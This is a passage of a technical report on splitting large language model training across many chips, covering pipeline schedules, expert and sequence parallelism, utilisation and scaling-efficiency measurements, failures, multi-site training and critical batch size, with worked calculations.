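The drawback of splitting a model into stages is that the stages have to wait for one another. If the whole batch went through together, only one stage would be working at any moment, and each of 16 stages would be idle 94% of the time. Engineers instead split the batch into small pieces, called microbatches, so that several stages can work at once.

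Suppose there are p stages and m microbatches, and that each stage takes one unit of time per microbatch. The last stage waits p − 1 units for the first microbatch to arrive and then works for m units. The backward pass is the same in reverse. Every stage has the same amount of work, so every stage is idle for the same share of the time:

idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

With 16 stages and 64 microbatches, this is 15/79, or 19%. With 32 microbatches it would be 32%.

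Adding copies of the model also leaves fewer microbatches to fill each pipeline, because data and pipeline parallelism divide the same batch. If the example run has 32 copies, each receives 64 sequences, enough for 64 microbatches of one sequence. Doubling the number of copies leaves 32 sequences for each, which raises the idle share.

The formula assumes that the stages are equally fast. If they are not, the slowest stage limits the speed of all the others, as *HAPMoE* (2026) notes. One stage that takes 10% longer than the rest slows a long run by about 10%. Engineers therefore try to give every stage the same amount of work, which is difficult when the layers differ.

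Interleaving cuts the idle time by giving each chip several separate groups of layers. In the example, a stage would hold four groups of two layers instead of one group of eight, and each microbatch would pass through the whole chain of chips four times. The wait for the first piece of work is a quarter as long. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula for the idle share becomes (p − 1) / (p − 1 + i × m), which gives 15/271, or about 5.5%. But activations cross between chips about four times as often. In the example, interleaving adds 0.1 seconds of traffic per step and saves 1.1 seconds of waiting (own calculations).

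Zero-bubble schedules reduce a pipeline's idle time (the "bubble") by reordering work in the backward pass. That pass calculates gradients for the activations, which the previous stage is waiting for, and gradients for the weights, which no other stage needs yet. A chip can therefore put off the weight gradients until it would otherwise be idle. One such schedule, ZB-H2, removes the idle time entirely if there are at least 2p − 1 microbatches, which means 31 here.

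This schedule takes about twice the memory of an interleaved one, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. They call this negligible on large clusters, which have plenty of memory in total, but a single chip may still run short. With 8-way tensor parallelism, 16 stages and sharded optimiser records, each chip in the example holds about 34 GB of parameters, gradients and optimiser records and 29 GB of activations, which fits in 80 GB. Doubling the activations brings the total to about 91 GB, which is too much for an 80 GB chip but would fit on a newer one with 141 GB (own calculations).

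DeepSeek's own schedule, DualPipe, feeds microbatches into the pipeline from both ends. It also pairs the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another, so that one can compute while the other communicates. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives formulas for the idle time of DualPipe and two other schedules. The table below applies them to 16 stages and 64 microbatches, assuming that each half of the backward pass takes as long as the forward pass and that communication takes no time.

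| Schedule (own calculations) | Idle share | Microbatches whose activations a chip stores |
|---|---|---|
| All forward passes, then all backward passes (GPipe) | 19% | 64 |
| Alternating forward and backward passes | 19% | Up to 16 |
| Alternating, interleaved fourfold | 5.5% | About 20 |
| Zero-bubble version that uses no extra memory (ZB1P) | 7.2% | Up to 16 |
| DualPipe | 6.8% | Up to 17, plus a second copy of the stage's parameters |
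| Full zero-bubble schedule (ZB-H2) | 0% | About 31 |

On these assumptions, DualPipe is barely better than ZB1P, which needs less memory. DualPipe's advantage depends on overlapping communication with computation, and DeepSeek had a lot of communication to overlap, because exchanges between experts took about as long as the arithmetic in its run.

### Experts, and the problem of uneven load

Expert parallelism needs two exchanges in every sparse layer, one to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and one to return the results. Engineers call this pattern all-to-all because any chip may have to send tokens to any other.

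The traffic levels off as the number of chips grows. Going from 8 chips to 64 raises the factor (E − 1)/E only from 0.88 to 0.98, which means 12% more words (own calculation). But 64 chips fill eight ordinary servers, so most of those words travel over the slower network between them. Sending each token to several experts multiplies the traffic further, a case Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave out of their formula.

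DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. Its experts are spread over 64 chips in eight servers, and each token goes to 8 experts. If those were chosen at random, a typical token would go to about five servers (own calculation). DeepSeek capped the number at four. Each token crosses the slower network between servers at most once per destination server, and the faster links inside that server then carry it to the right chips.

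For its next generation of models, DeepSeek dropped the cap and overlapped communication with arithmetic in smaller steps. *DeepSeek-V4* divides a layer's experts into "waves". While the chips compute one wave, they receive tokens for the next and return results from the previous one. In the larger V4 model, each visit by a token to an expert takes 6 × h × w operations and moves 3 × h bytes, where h is the width of the model and w is the width of the expert. That is 2w, or 6,144, operations per byte. If a chip's operations per second divided by its link's bytes per second is below this number, all of the communication can take place during the arithmetic without adding time.

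A chip that does 1e15 operations per second therefore needs a link of about 163 GB per second. The smaller V4 model has narrower experts and would need 244 GB per second (own calculations). Designers who make models sparser by using many small experts need faster links to keep the chips busy.

Uneven routing is harder to fix. The router decides during training where the tokens go, and it does not spread them evenly. The other chips wait for the busiest one. If that chip receives 50% more tokens than average, the average chip is idle for a third of the time spent on the experts (own calculation). In bad cases, the tokens sent to one chip do not fit in its memory and the run fails. *UltraEP* (2026) finds that imbalance gets worse as developers spread experts over more chips. Each chip then holds fewer experts, so popular and unpopular ones balance out less.

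Imbalance also reinforces itself, because experts that receive more tokens learn more and the router then picks them more often, while neglected experts stop learning. DeepSeek-V3 counters this by adding a small adjustment to each expert's score. After each step, it lowers the adjustment by a fixed amount if the expert was overloaded and raises it by the same amount if the expert was underused. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer explains that this works poorly for Kimi K3, which has 896 experts per layer and uses 16 for each token, because the adjustments either overshoot or arrive too slowly. Moonshot instead uses the scores in one batch to calculate the adjustment that would have given each expert its fair share of tokens, and applies it at the next step.

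That still leaves some error, so Moonshot also balances the chips directly. Its software library *MoonEP* checks where the router has sent the current tokens and copies a few busy experts to other chips before the computation starts. Every chip then processes exactly the same number of tokens, however lopsided the routing, but copying experts uses memory and adds traffic. Open Source For You reports that Moonshot released the library in July 2026 as part of the work behind a claimed 2.5-fold gain in Kimi K3's scaling efficiency. That gain also reflects other changes, so balancing's share of it is unclear.

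### Splitting a long text

Sequence parallelism divides a single text among several chips. Many engineers now call this context parallelism and use "sequence parallelism" for a way of dividing activations among chips that already share a layer. Most of the computation in a layer handles each token separately, so it needs no extra communication. Attention does need it, because each token draws on all the tokens before it. In *K2-Horizon*, each chip keeps one continuous piece of the text and collects keys and values, the records of earlier tokens that attention uses, from the other chips.

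Splitting each sequence across chips reduces the memory each chip needs, because long sequences produce a lot of activations. It also lets more chips work on a batch that contains few sequences. The K2-Horizon team trained its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, on about 33.6 million tokens per step. That is 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, but only 64 sequences of 524,288 tokens, the length used in the final stages. If eight chips shared each layer and each group received whole sequences, at most 512 chips could be used. The team split each sequence four ways, which raises the limit to 2,048 chips (own calculations).

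The pieces do not take equal time, because a token near the end of a text attends to more earlier tokens than one near the start. If four chips hold consecutive quarters of a text, the last does seven times as much attention work as the first (own calculation). This imbalance matters a great deal for very long texts, where attention takes up most of the arithmetic, but little for short ones.

*DeepSeek-V4* needed a special way to split a sequence of tokens across chips. Its attention merges the records of neighbouring tokens into compressed entries, and a group of neighbours can straddle two chips. Each chip therefore passes its last few records to the next chip before compressing, and the chips then exchange only the compressed entries.

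### Two layouts for a trillion parameters

Two possible layouts for the example run both use 128 chips for each copy of the model and run 32 copies, so their gradient traffic is identical. The combined layout uses 8-way tensor parallelism within each server and a 16-stage pipeline between servers, interleaved fourfold. The stretched layout has no pipeline and splits every layer across all 128 chips.

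| Seconds per step (own calculations) | Combined: 8 tensor × 16 pipeline × 32 data | Stretched: 128 tensor × 32 data |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at peak speed | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Pipeline idle time | 0.4 | 0 |
| Tensor traffic | 1.2 | 24 |
| Pipeline traffic | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gradient traffic | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total, if nothing overlaps | 8.4 | 31 |

The stretched layout sends 6.5 times as many words between chips that share a layer, and over slower links. The 24-second figure is for the case where all this traffic crosses the slower network. Engineers could arrange the grid so that traffic in the heavier of its two directions stays inside a server, which would cut the 24 seconds to about 13 and the total to about 20. The run would still take more than twice as long as with the combined layout. Neither total is a prediction of actual training speed, because chips do not reach their peak speed and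 good software overlaps some of the traffic with computation.

Combining methods generally makes sense because the chip count is the product of their degrees, while total traffic is the sum of the traffic from each method. Going from 32 copies of the model to 64 doubles the number of chips and roughly doubles the gradient traffic, but doesn't change the total traffic from the other methods. Doubling the copies again adds twice as much traffic as the previous doubling did, so doubling another method's degree soon adds less.

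Erdil and Schneider-Joseph turn this into a rule for dense models on large clusters. Apart from a constant, total traffic has the form

A × D + B × p + C × √T

where A, B and C depend on the model and the batch, and D × p × T equals the number of chips. At the minimum, a small percentage increase in any one degree must add the same traffic as the same percentage increase in another. Otherwise, engineers could save traffic by raising one and lowering the other. This makes A × D, B × p and half of C × √T equal, so D and p must both grow in step with √T. If D and p double, T quadruples, and the cluster becomes 16 times larger. The best tensor degree therefore grows as the square root of the number of chips, and the best data and pipeline degrees grow as its fourth root.

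For clusters of today's size, this rule is a poor guide to the actual numbers. In the example, the formula gives no tensor parallelism and about 21 copies, each with a pipeline of about 195 stages, although the model has only 128 layers. Even a 128-stage pipeline with 64 microbatches would be idle two-thirds of the time (own calculations). As Erdil and Schneider-Joseph acknowledge, the formula gives every word of data sent equal weight and ignores idle time. The advice to spread the splitting over several methods still holds.

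### Layouts in real training runs

Google's GPipe (2019) made pipelines with microbatches practical. *Green Architectural Tactics in ML-enabled Systems* (2026) reports that GPipe handled models of up to 83.9 billion parameters with almost linear gains in speed. Nvidia's Megatron-LM split the matrices inside attention and the other parts of each layer. A later Megatron system by Narayanan and colleagues combined tensor, pipeline and data parallelism and introduced the interleaved schedule. Expert parallelism developed alongside these methods, and OpenAI describes how Google's GShard used it to reach 600 billion parameters by splitting only the sparse layers and copying everything else onto each chip.

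| Model | Tensor | Pipeline | Expert | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's trillion-parameter test (2021) | 8 | 64 | None | 3,072 |
| Falcon-180B (2023) | 8 | 8 | None | 4,096 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 8 | 16 | None | 16,384 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | None | 16 | 64 | 2,048 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | None listed | 16 | 16 | Any multiple of 256 |
| K2-Horizon 375B (2026) | 8 | None | 8, on the same chips | Not stated |

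The dense models are all split the same way, with tensor parallelism within a server, enough pipeline stages for a copy to fit in memory, and data parallelism across the remaining chips. Falcon-180B's training run, for instance, used 64 copies of the model, each split across 64 chips.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how sparsity changes the choice. DeepSeek saved enough memory elsewhere to avoid tensor parallelism, which it considered to have high overhead. Each of the 16 pipeline stages used 128 chips, which held two copies of the stage's experts and 128 copies of its attention layers (own calculation). Each copy of the experts was spread over 64 chips, while every chip had its own copy of the attention layers and ran different tokens through it. DeepSeek also sharded the optimiser records.

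Moonshot chose something similar for Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). *Dion3* (2026), a paper on optimisers, describes groups of 256 chips, with 16 pipeline stages and 16-way expert parallelism within each stage, and a batch of 67 million tokens. InfoQ (2025) reports that Moonshot could train on any multiple of 32 eight-chip servers. Since 32 servers make up one group of 256 chips, Moonshot could add whole groups when more servers became free, without splitting the model differently.

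K2-Horizon, which is unrelated to Kimi K2, does not use a pipeline. Its team splits each layer and distributes the experts across the eight chips of one server, so no token leaves the server to reach an expert. The rest of the parallelism is fully sharded data parallelism. The team had found with an earlier model that a pipeline's idle time outweighed its memory savings, and judged that the same was true for K2-Horizon.

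This layout is sensible for a moderate number of chips but would be hard to scale to many more. At the precisions the team used, each chip must receive about 375 GB of parameters and gradients per step, which takes 7.5 seconds at 50 GB per second. The arithmetic for a step would also take 7.5 seconds on about 1,500 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second. On a larger cluster, the transfers would take longer than the arithmetic, even if each chip handled its share of the batch in a single pass (own calculations). A developer with 100,000 chips would need a much larger batch, faster links or another way to split the model.

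None of these runs raised the tensor degree above 8, although it would grow fastest under the square-root rule. Llama 3 used four times as many chips as Falcon-180B, with twice as many pipeline stages and twice as many copies of the model. Servers at the time had eight chips, and that limit influenced the choice of tensor degree more than the rule did.

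## Measuring how throughput changes as chips are added

In real training runs, chips usually perform the model's calculations at between a fifth and a half of their peak speed. Adding chips nearly always makes a run faster, but the speedup depends largely on whether the batch grows with the cluster. This matters more as clusters grow, and *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* (Rahman, 2024) traces their growth from 800 GPUs for a Google model in 2016 to 16,384 for Llama 3 in 2024. Published speeds are hard to compare because engineers measure them in several ways.

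### What a utilisation figure counts

Engineers work out utilisation by timing training steps:

utilisation = tokens per second × operations per token / combined peak speed of the chips

The first term is a plain measurement, but the other two involve choices that can change the result by a factor of two or more.

Model utilisation, the measure used so far, leaves out work that chips repeat to save memory, while hardware utilisation counts it. With full recomputation, the chips do about 8 operations per parameter for each token instead of 6, so hardware utilisation is a third higher than model utilisation for the same run.

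In Nvidia's 2021 test of a trillion-parameter model, Narayanan and colleagues reported 163 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) per chip, or 52% of the A100's peak of 312 TFLOP/s. That figure counts recomputation, which the formula of 6 operations per parameter per token leaves out. By that formula, their estimate of 84 days to train on 450 billion tokens with 3,072 chips implies only 121 useful TFLOP/s per chip, or 39% of peak. A forecaster who combined the 52% with the formula would expect the run to take 63 days instead of 84 (own calculations).

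Engineers also disagree about whether to count the operations used for attention. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the operations per token as 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × width × sequence length. Some engineers leave out the second term, which covers attention. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) includes it for a model of about 8 billion parameters and sequences of 8,192 tokens. Attention makes up 22% of that total (own calculation), so leaving it out would lower the reported utilisation by 22% at the same speed.

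The number format causes the most confusion. A chip's peak speed roughly doubles when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, so the same run has about half the utilisation when measured against the 8-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion* trains in 4-bit numbers but divides its training speed by the 16-bit peak, so its utilisation can exceed 100%. This is a legitimate measure of effective training speed, but not of how busy the chips are.

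DeepSeek-V3's training looks about twice as efficient when measured against the chip's 16-bit peak as against its 8-bit peak. DeepSeek trained the model mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, and pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 343 trillion operations per second on each chip, which is 35% of the 16-bit peak and 17% of the 8-bit peak (own calculation).

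Finally, some figures describe a run's peak and others its average. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a peak utilisation of 31% and an average of 21% for a run on A100 chips. A plan based on the peak would have underestimated the run's length by about a third.

### The record since 2019

The table below compares model utilisation as consistently as the sources allow. The figure for PaLM, a Google model from 2022, comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, and the range for Llama 3 comes from *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). The last row is from *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), which reports a total of 1.3e19 operations per second on Nvidia's GB300 chips. The table assumes that each of these chips has a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion operations per second, the figure *Format-Aware Fusion* uses for a chip in a 72-chip rack.

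| Year | Model | Chips | Number format | Model utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Megatron-LM, 8.3 billion, dense | 512 V100 | 16-bit | 24%, perhaps including recomputation (own calculation) |
| 2021 | Megatron-LM, 1 trillion, dense (speed test) | 3,072 A100 | 16-bit | 39% (own calculation) |
| 2022 | PaLM, 540 billion, dense | 6,144 TPU v4 | 16-bit | 46% |
| 2024 | Llama 3, 405 billion, dense | Up to 16,384 H100 | 16-bit | 38–43% |
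| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion, sparse | 2,048 H800 | Mostly 8-bit | 35% of 16-bit peak, 17% of 8-bit peak (own calculation) |
| 2026 | Beam, sparse | B300 | Measured against 16-bit peak | 21% |
| 2026 | Nvidia internal model, 2 trillion, sparse (speed test) | 12,288 GB300 | Measured against 16-bit peak | 42% (own calculation) |

Utilisation has shown no clear rise since 2021. The better results stay around 40%, and the runs differ too much to give a yearly rate. Each chip does far more work, however. Nvidia's 2026 test achieved 1,060 trillion operations per second per chip, nearly nine times as many as its 2021 test (own calculation). Utilisation was 39% in the 2021 test and 42% in the 2026 test, which would mean efficiency held steady. But if the 2026 chips did their arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, they used only 21% of the relevant peak, which would be a large fall.

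Utilisation is hard to keep constant as chips get faster, because the links between them have not sped up as much. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, ran the same 7-billion-parameter training job on A100 and H100 chips, using the best layout they could find for each. The H100 has more than three times the 16-bit peak speed, but its links to other chips in the server are only 50% faster. Utilisation fell from 60% on the A100 to 41% on the H100. Each H100 did 2.2 times as much useful work per second as an A100 (own calculation), while a forecaster who held utilisation constant would have expected 3.2 times as much.

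### Growing the batch or keeping it fixed

Scaling efficiency compares the gain in speed with the growth of the cluster:

scaling efficiency = increase in speed / increase in number of chips

If four times as many chips train three times as fast, efficiency is 75%. In a strong-scaling test, the batch stays the same size, so each chip gets less of it. In a weak-scaling test, the batch grows with the cluster, so each chip has as much work as before.

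Weak scaling nearly always gives the better figure because each chip keeps enough arithmetic to cover its communication time. But a larger batch shortens training only if it reduces the number of steps. Beyond the critical batch size, further increases save few steps, so a cluster can process tokens at 98% efficiency and still finish training hardly any sooner. For a run already at that size, only the strong-scaling figure is of much use.

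Fernandez and colleagues measured both on clusters of eight-chip H100 servers. They trained models with the Llama 2 design, timing 60 steps for each setting and discarding the first ten. In the weak-scaling test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 2,048 chips, using only sharded data parallelism and two sequences per chip. Between 128 and 2,048 chips, the work done by each chip fell by 37%. Sixteen times as many chips therefore processed tokens about ten times as fast (own calculation). Power use per chip fell by only 6%, so the cluster did much less work per unit of electricity.

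This happened even though the amount of data each chip receives in sharded data parallelism barely depends on the number of chips. The cause was delay in the communication software, which passed slices of the parameters around a ring of chips. Each hand-off added a small delay, and longer rings needed more hand-offs. Fernandez and colleagues found that beyond 128 chips, the arithmetic did not last long enough to overlap with all the communication.

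The 37% loss is mostly due to the choice of layout. Adding tensor parallelism at 2,048 chips raised throughput by 53% because it shortened each ring, which brought each chip back to about 96% of its speed at 128 chips (own calculation). The true loss is probably a bit larger than the remaining 4%, since a better layout might have sped up the smaller cluster too. Still, forecasters should not assume that large clusters always lose 37%.

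Their harsher strong-scaling test kept the batch at 32 sequences and used the best layout for each number of chips. Utilisation fell from 40% on 16 chips to under 15% on 256, so sixteen times as many chips gave less than six times the speed (own calculation). But the batch was only 131,000 tokens, or 512 tokens per chip per step on 256 chips. K2-Horizon's batch of 33.6 million tokens is 256 times larger. Fernandez and colleagues also tested models of 7 and 70 billion parameters at sizes closer to real pre-training, and going from 512 to 2,048 chips with a fixed batch still cut utilisation by more than 30%.

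Later teams have done better:

| Test | Chips | Batch | Scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues, 7 billion, sharding only | 128 to 2,048 | Grows | 63% |
| Fernandez and colleagues, 7 billion, best layout | 16 to 256 | Fixed | Under 38% (own calculation) |
| Apertus (2025) | 32 to 4,096 | Fixed | 80% |
| Mula, 220 billion, sparse (2026) | 384 to 12,288 | Grows | About 90% |
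| Nvidia internal model, 2 trillion, sparse (2026) | 4,096 to 12,288 | Grows | 98% |

*Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, shows how much batch size matters. With the batch fixed at 16.8 million tokens, a cluster with 128 times as many GPUs as the smallest one tested was about 102 times as fast (own calculation). Even on the full 4,096 GPUs, each GPU had 4,096 tokens per step, eight times as many as in the small-batch test by Fernandez and colleagues.

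Sparse models may also lose efficiency because tokens flow unevenly to experts. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) tests this on the Aurora supercomputer, where each GPU has two tiles. Efficiency dropped by about 10% once the run passed a thousand tiles, then stayed near 90% up to 12,288. Repeating the test with a router that gave every expert the same number of tokens produced much the same curve, so uneven routing doesn't explain the drop.

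Sending tokens to experts takes time even when the load is balanced. *X-MoE* (2025) reports training a 55-billion-parameter sparse model with a fixed batch on 128 to 1,024 GPUs. Its software was faster than an older system at smaller scales, but the two performed about equally at 1,024 GPUs because delays in the exchanges between experts dominated. For dense models, *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports roughly linear gains from data parallelism up to 128 servers. Making the model larger on the same servers reduced performance because the parameters took up memory that the batch had used.

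Software can recover some of these losses. Fan and colleagues started from the fact that, in sharded data parallelism, a chip can fetch parameters long before it needs them. Existing systems often fetch the parameters for a whole block of operations at once, and the first multiplication waits for all of them. Nvidia's new system schedules a separate fetch for each multiplication, early enough to hide the transfer but late enough to save memory. On 256 to 1,024 chips, it was 5–55% faster than Nvidia's earlier sharded system, and 27–31% faster than a tuned pipeline layout on a stand-in for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. (Nvidia tuned both sides of these comparisons.)

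This method still needs enough tokens. By Fan and colleagues' formula, with many chips sharing the parameters,

arithmetic time / fetch time ≈ 2 × tokens per expert × bandwidth / (bytes per parameter × chip speed)

The number of tokens needed to hide the time spent fetching an expert doesn't depend on the expert's size. A chip doing 1e15 operations per second needs about 20,000 tokens per expert with a 50 GB per second link, or about 6,000 at 160 GB per second (own calculations). When developers add chips and keep the batch fixed, they can keep this many tokens per expert by spreading the experts more widely, but then more tokens have to travel between chips. With a fixed batch, the 2-trillion-parameter model's efficiency was 92% instead of 98%. That is a very good result at 12,288 chips, but it doesn't show how efficient clusters ten times larger would be.

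### What the MLPerf benchmark adds

MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons, measures how fast a system trains a model to a target quality (*Benchmark Suite Results*). This is closer to what developers want than tokens per second, because a larger batch improves the result only if the model reaches the target sooner.

In version 6.1, published in November 2026, 1,024 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips completed the DeepSeek-V3 test in 4.14 minutes, while the same number of GB300 chips took 8.03 minutes (NVIDIA, 2026). *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that going from 256 Vera Rubin chips to 1,024 cut the time from 16 minutes to about four, an efficiency of about 97%. Nvidia also entered a cluster of 10,240 GB300 chips, which was the fastest on this test in the round, and Microsoft Azure entered one with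 10,240 GB200 chips.

The 97% applies to a fairly small range. Results from the previous round, in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), extend further. CoreWeave, a cloud company, ran the DeepSeek-V3 test on three sizes of GB300 cluster:

| Chips | Minutes | Efficiency of the last doubling (own calculation) | Efficiency compared with 2,048 chips (own calculation) |
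|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | | |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 90% | 90% |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 76% | 69% |

CoreWeave's description of this as "near-linear" is generous, because the second doubling was clearly worse than the first. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first alone would have been too optimistic. Cisco reported 76–80% efficiency for a single doubling on its networks. If that rate held for three doublings, eight times as many chips would give only about four times the speed (own calculation).

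Some of this loss may come from less efficient learning rather than from the network. If a team enlarges the batch to keep more chips busy, the model may need more tokens to reach the target. Benchmark times therefore depend on the training settings as well as the hardware. Hewlett Packard Enterprise engineers cut the time for Llama 3.1 405B on one 72-chip rack from 475 minutes to 158 by shortening the warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises. Reducing the batch as well cut the time to 50 minutes on the same rack.

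These tests are also extremely short. The 4.14-minute result took 71 chip-hours (own calculation), compared with the 2.66 million that DeepSeek used to pre-train the real model on slower chips. A run of a few minutes shows whether the chips can work together at full speed, but not how long they will keep doing so.

### Failures and slow chips

Nearly all large runs are synchronous, meaning every copy of the model must finish its share of a step before any can start the next. In an ordinary setup, one broken chip can therefore stop the whole cluster. All the chips then have to go back to the last saved version of the model, losing the work done since.

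Meta's report on Llama 3 lists 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Most were due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training because it had automated most of the recovery.

The same rate per chip would be much harder to live with on a larger cluster. If every interruption stops the whole run,

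share of time kept = time between interruptions / (time between interruptions + time lost to each one)

| Chips (own calculations, at Meta's rate per chip) | Time between interruptions | Time kept, 10 minutes lost each time | Time kept, 3 minutes lost each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 95% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 75% | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 23% | 50% |

To keep the same share of useful time, developers have to make recovery faster, or chips more reliable, in proportion to the size of the cluster. A large enough cluster would spend most of its time restarting if nobody improved either. (At Meta's rate, the 71-chip-hour MLPerf run would meet an interruption about once in 700 attempts.)

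Developers can reduce the time lost to failures. The Apertus team kept spare servers ready so that a failed server did not delay the restart. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe fault-tolerant systems in which a failure affects only a few other chips while the rest keep running. They considered Google well ahead in this area. They also note that the leading labs had mostly stopped publishing their methods, which makes it hard to tell how much recovery has improved since Meta's run.

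The first steps after a restart can also be slow, which adds to the time lost while the chips are idle. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% in steady running and 18% over all the steps executed, including the warm-up after restarts. The second figure is about one-seventh lower (own calculation), a loss that a figure for steady running would leave out.

Slow chips can reduce throughput as much as broken ones, because all the other chips have to wait for them. Patel and colleagues describe a run at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in which more and more chips became slightly slower over about 11,500 steps, and utilisation fell from 40% to 30%. ByteDance's engineers then found the slow chips, removed them and restarted from a saved copy, which brought utilisation back to its earlier level. A 60-step test, like those of Fernandez and colleagues, would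 not have shown this decline.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that assigning servers at random on a 512-GPU cluster can make training two to three times slower, because traffic congests shared parts of the network.

Chips also sometimes return wrong results without an error message. Patel and colleagues write that all companies with large GPU clusters regularly experience this. Some of these errors cause sudden jumps in the size of the gradients, but others leave no obvious trace. Throughput figures do not include the harm from these errors, since a cluster can process tokens at full speed while training a model with corrupted numbers.

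### Training across several sites

A single site may not have enough electricity for the largest clusters, so developers have started to spread training runs across several sites. According to Patel and colleagues, Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across multiple data centres. In 2024, it was expanding a group of sites around Omaha, three of them about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away. OpenAI and Microsoft planned to connect campuses across the United States.

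Distance between chips adds delay, and how much this slows training depends on how the work is split. Patel and colleagues calculate that a signal takes 43 milliseconds to travel from one US coast to the other and back, which they consider hard to overcome for standard synchronous training. In the trillion-parameter example from the previous section, each chip takes part in about 1,000 tensor-parallel exchanges per step, so adding a 43-millisecond round trip to each would add 43 seconds to a step of about 8 seconds. Copies of the model average their gradients only once per step, so a single round trip would add just 0.5% (own calculations). Developers can therefore put different copies on different coasts, as long as each copy stays at one site and the software combines gradients locally before sending them.

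Bandwidth is the larger problem for such a run. With two sites, each has to receive about 2 TB of gradients per step at 16-bit precision. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second line, this takes 160 seconds, which would make an 8-second step last about 20 times as long. Fitting the transfer into 8 seconds would require a connection of about 2 terabits per second (own calculations). Cables between nearby campuses can be built to carry that much, but it is a lot for an ordinary long-distance connection.

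The alternative is to exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes in their parameters since the last exchange, and a second optimiser uses this average to update a shared model, from which all the sites start again.

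With 500 steps between exchanges, the two sites in the example would communicate once every 70 minutes. Waiting 160 seconds each time would make the run only 4% longer, even over the 100-gigabit line (own calculations). DiLoCo doesn't reduce communication within a site, where the chips that share a copy of the model still exchange activations and gradients at every step.

The model may learn less from each token. Between exchanges, each copy adapts to its own data and drifts away from the others, and averaging the drifted copies can produce a worse model than using all the data at every step. In the original tests, training with eight workers performed as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication, but the models had at most 400 million parameters.

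A 2025 paper from Google, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, fits scaling laws to DiLoCo with a fixed compute budget. For a given model size, splitting the work among more copies tended to raise the loss, but this penalty shrank as models grew. With a single copy, DiLoCo did better than standard data parallelism, which suggests that its second optimiser is useful even without multiple copies. DiLoCo also tolerated larger batches. The largest models in the study had about 10 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, so it is uncertain whether the penalty would keep shrinking at frontier scale.

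Training at two equal sites could be worthwhile even if it needed 10% more tokens to reach the same loss, because the pair would still do the useful work of 1.8 sites (own calculation). The trade-off gets worse as a developer adds sites, because each one adds another copy of the model that can drift from the others. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all used synchronous training, but they expected developers to move away from it as clusters grew.

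## Finding the largest training run that splitting allows

Training has to proceed in sequence in two ways, however many chips are used. Within a step, each layer needs the output of the layer before it. Each step also starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. A run therefore lasts at least as long as its number of steps multiplied by the time one step takes to pass forward and backward through all the layers.

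Larger models make this harder because they need more steps. At 20 tokens per parameter, the earlier trillion-parameter example needs 20 trillion tokens. With 4.2 million tokens per batch, that is 4.8 million steps, and finishing in 90 days leaves 1.6 seconds for each. A model ten times larger has 0.16 seconds per step and ten times as much arithmetic to do in each one (own calculations). More chips can do the extra arithmetic, but the wait between layers remains.

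If each batch has twice as many tokens and the model learns just as much from each token, training needs half as many steps, so each step can take twice as long without lengthening the run. The largest feasible run therefore depends on how far the batch can grow before the model learns less from each token.

### The critical batch size

A gradient calculated from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the data. When the batch is small, the estimate is mostly noise, and averaging over more tokens improves it a lot. As the batch grows, the estimate gets close to the true gradient, so doubling an already very large batch doubles the computation but barely improves the estimate.

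McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. Their gradient noise scale, in its simple form, is the variance of the gradient across training examples (added up over all parameters) divided by the squared length of the true gradient. The best possible progress in one step is then

progress per step = greatest possible progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

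Suppose the noise scale is 4 million tokens. A batch of 400,000 tokens gives 9% of the greatest possible progress, and doubling it raises that to 17%, so the extra tokens are nearly all useful. A batch of 40 million gives 91%, and doubling it raises that to only 95% (own calculations).

Averaged over a whole run, the same reasoning gives a trade-off between tokens and steps:

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch / critical batch)

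steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch / batch)

The critical batch size is the minimum number of tokens divided by the minimum number of steps, and the theory predicts that it roughly equals the noise scale.

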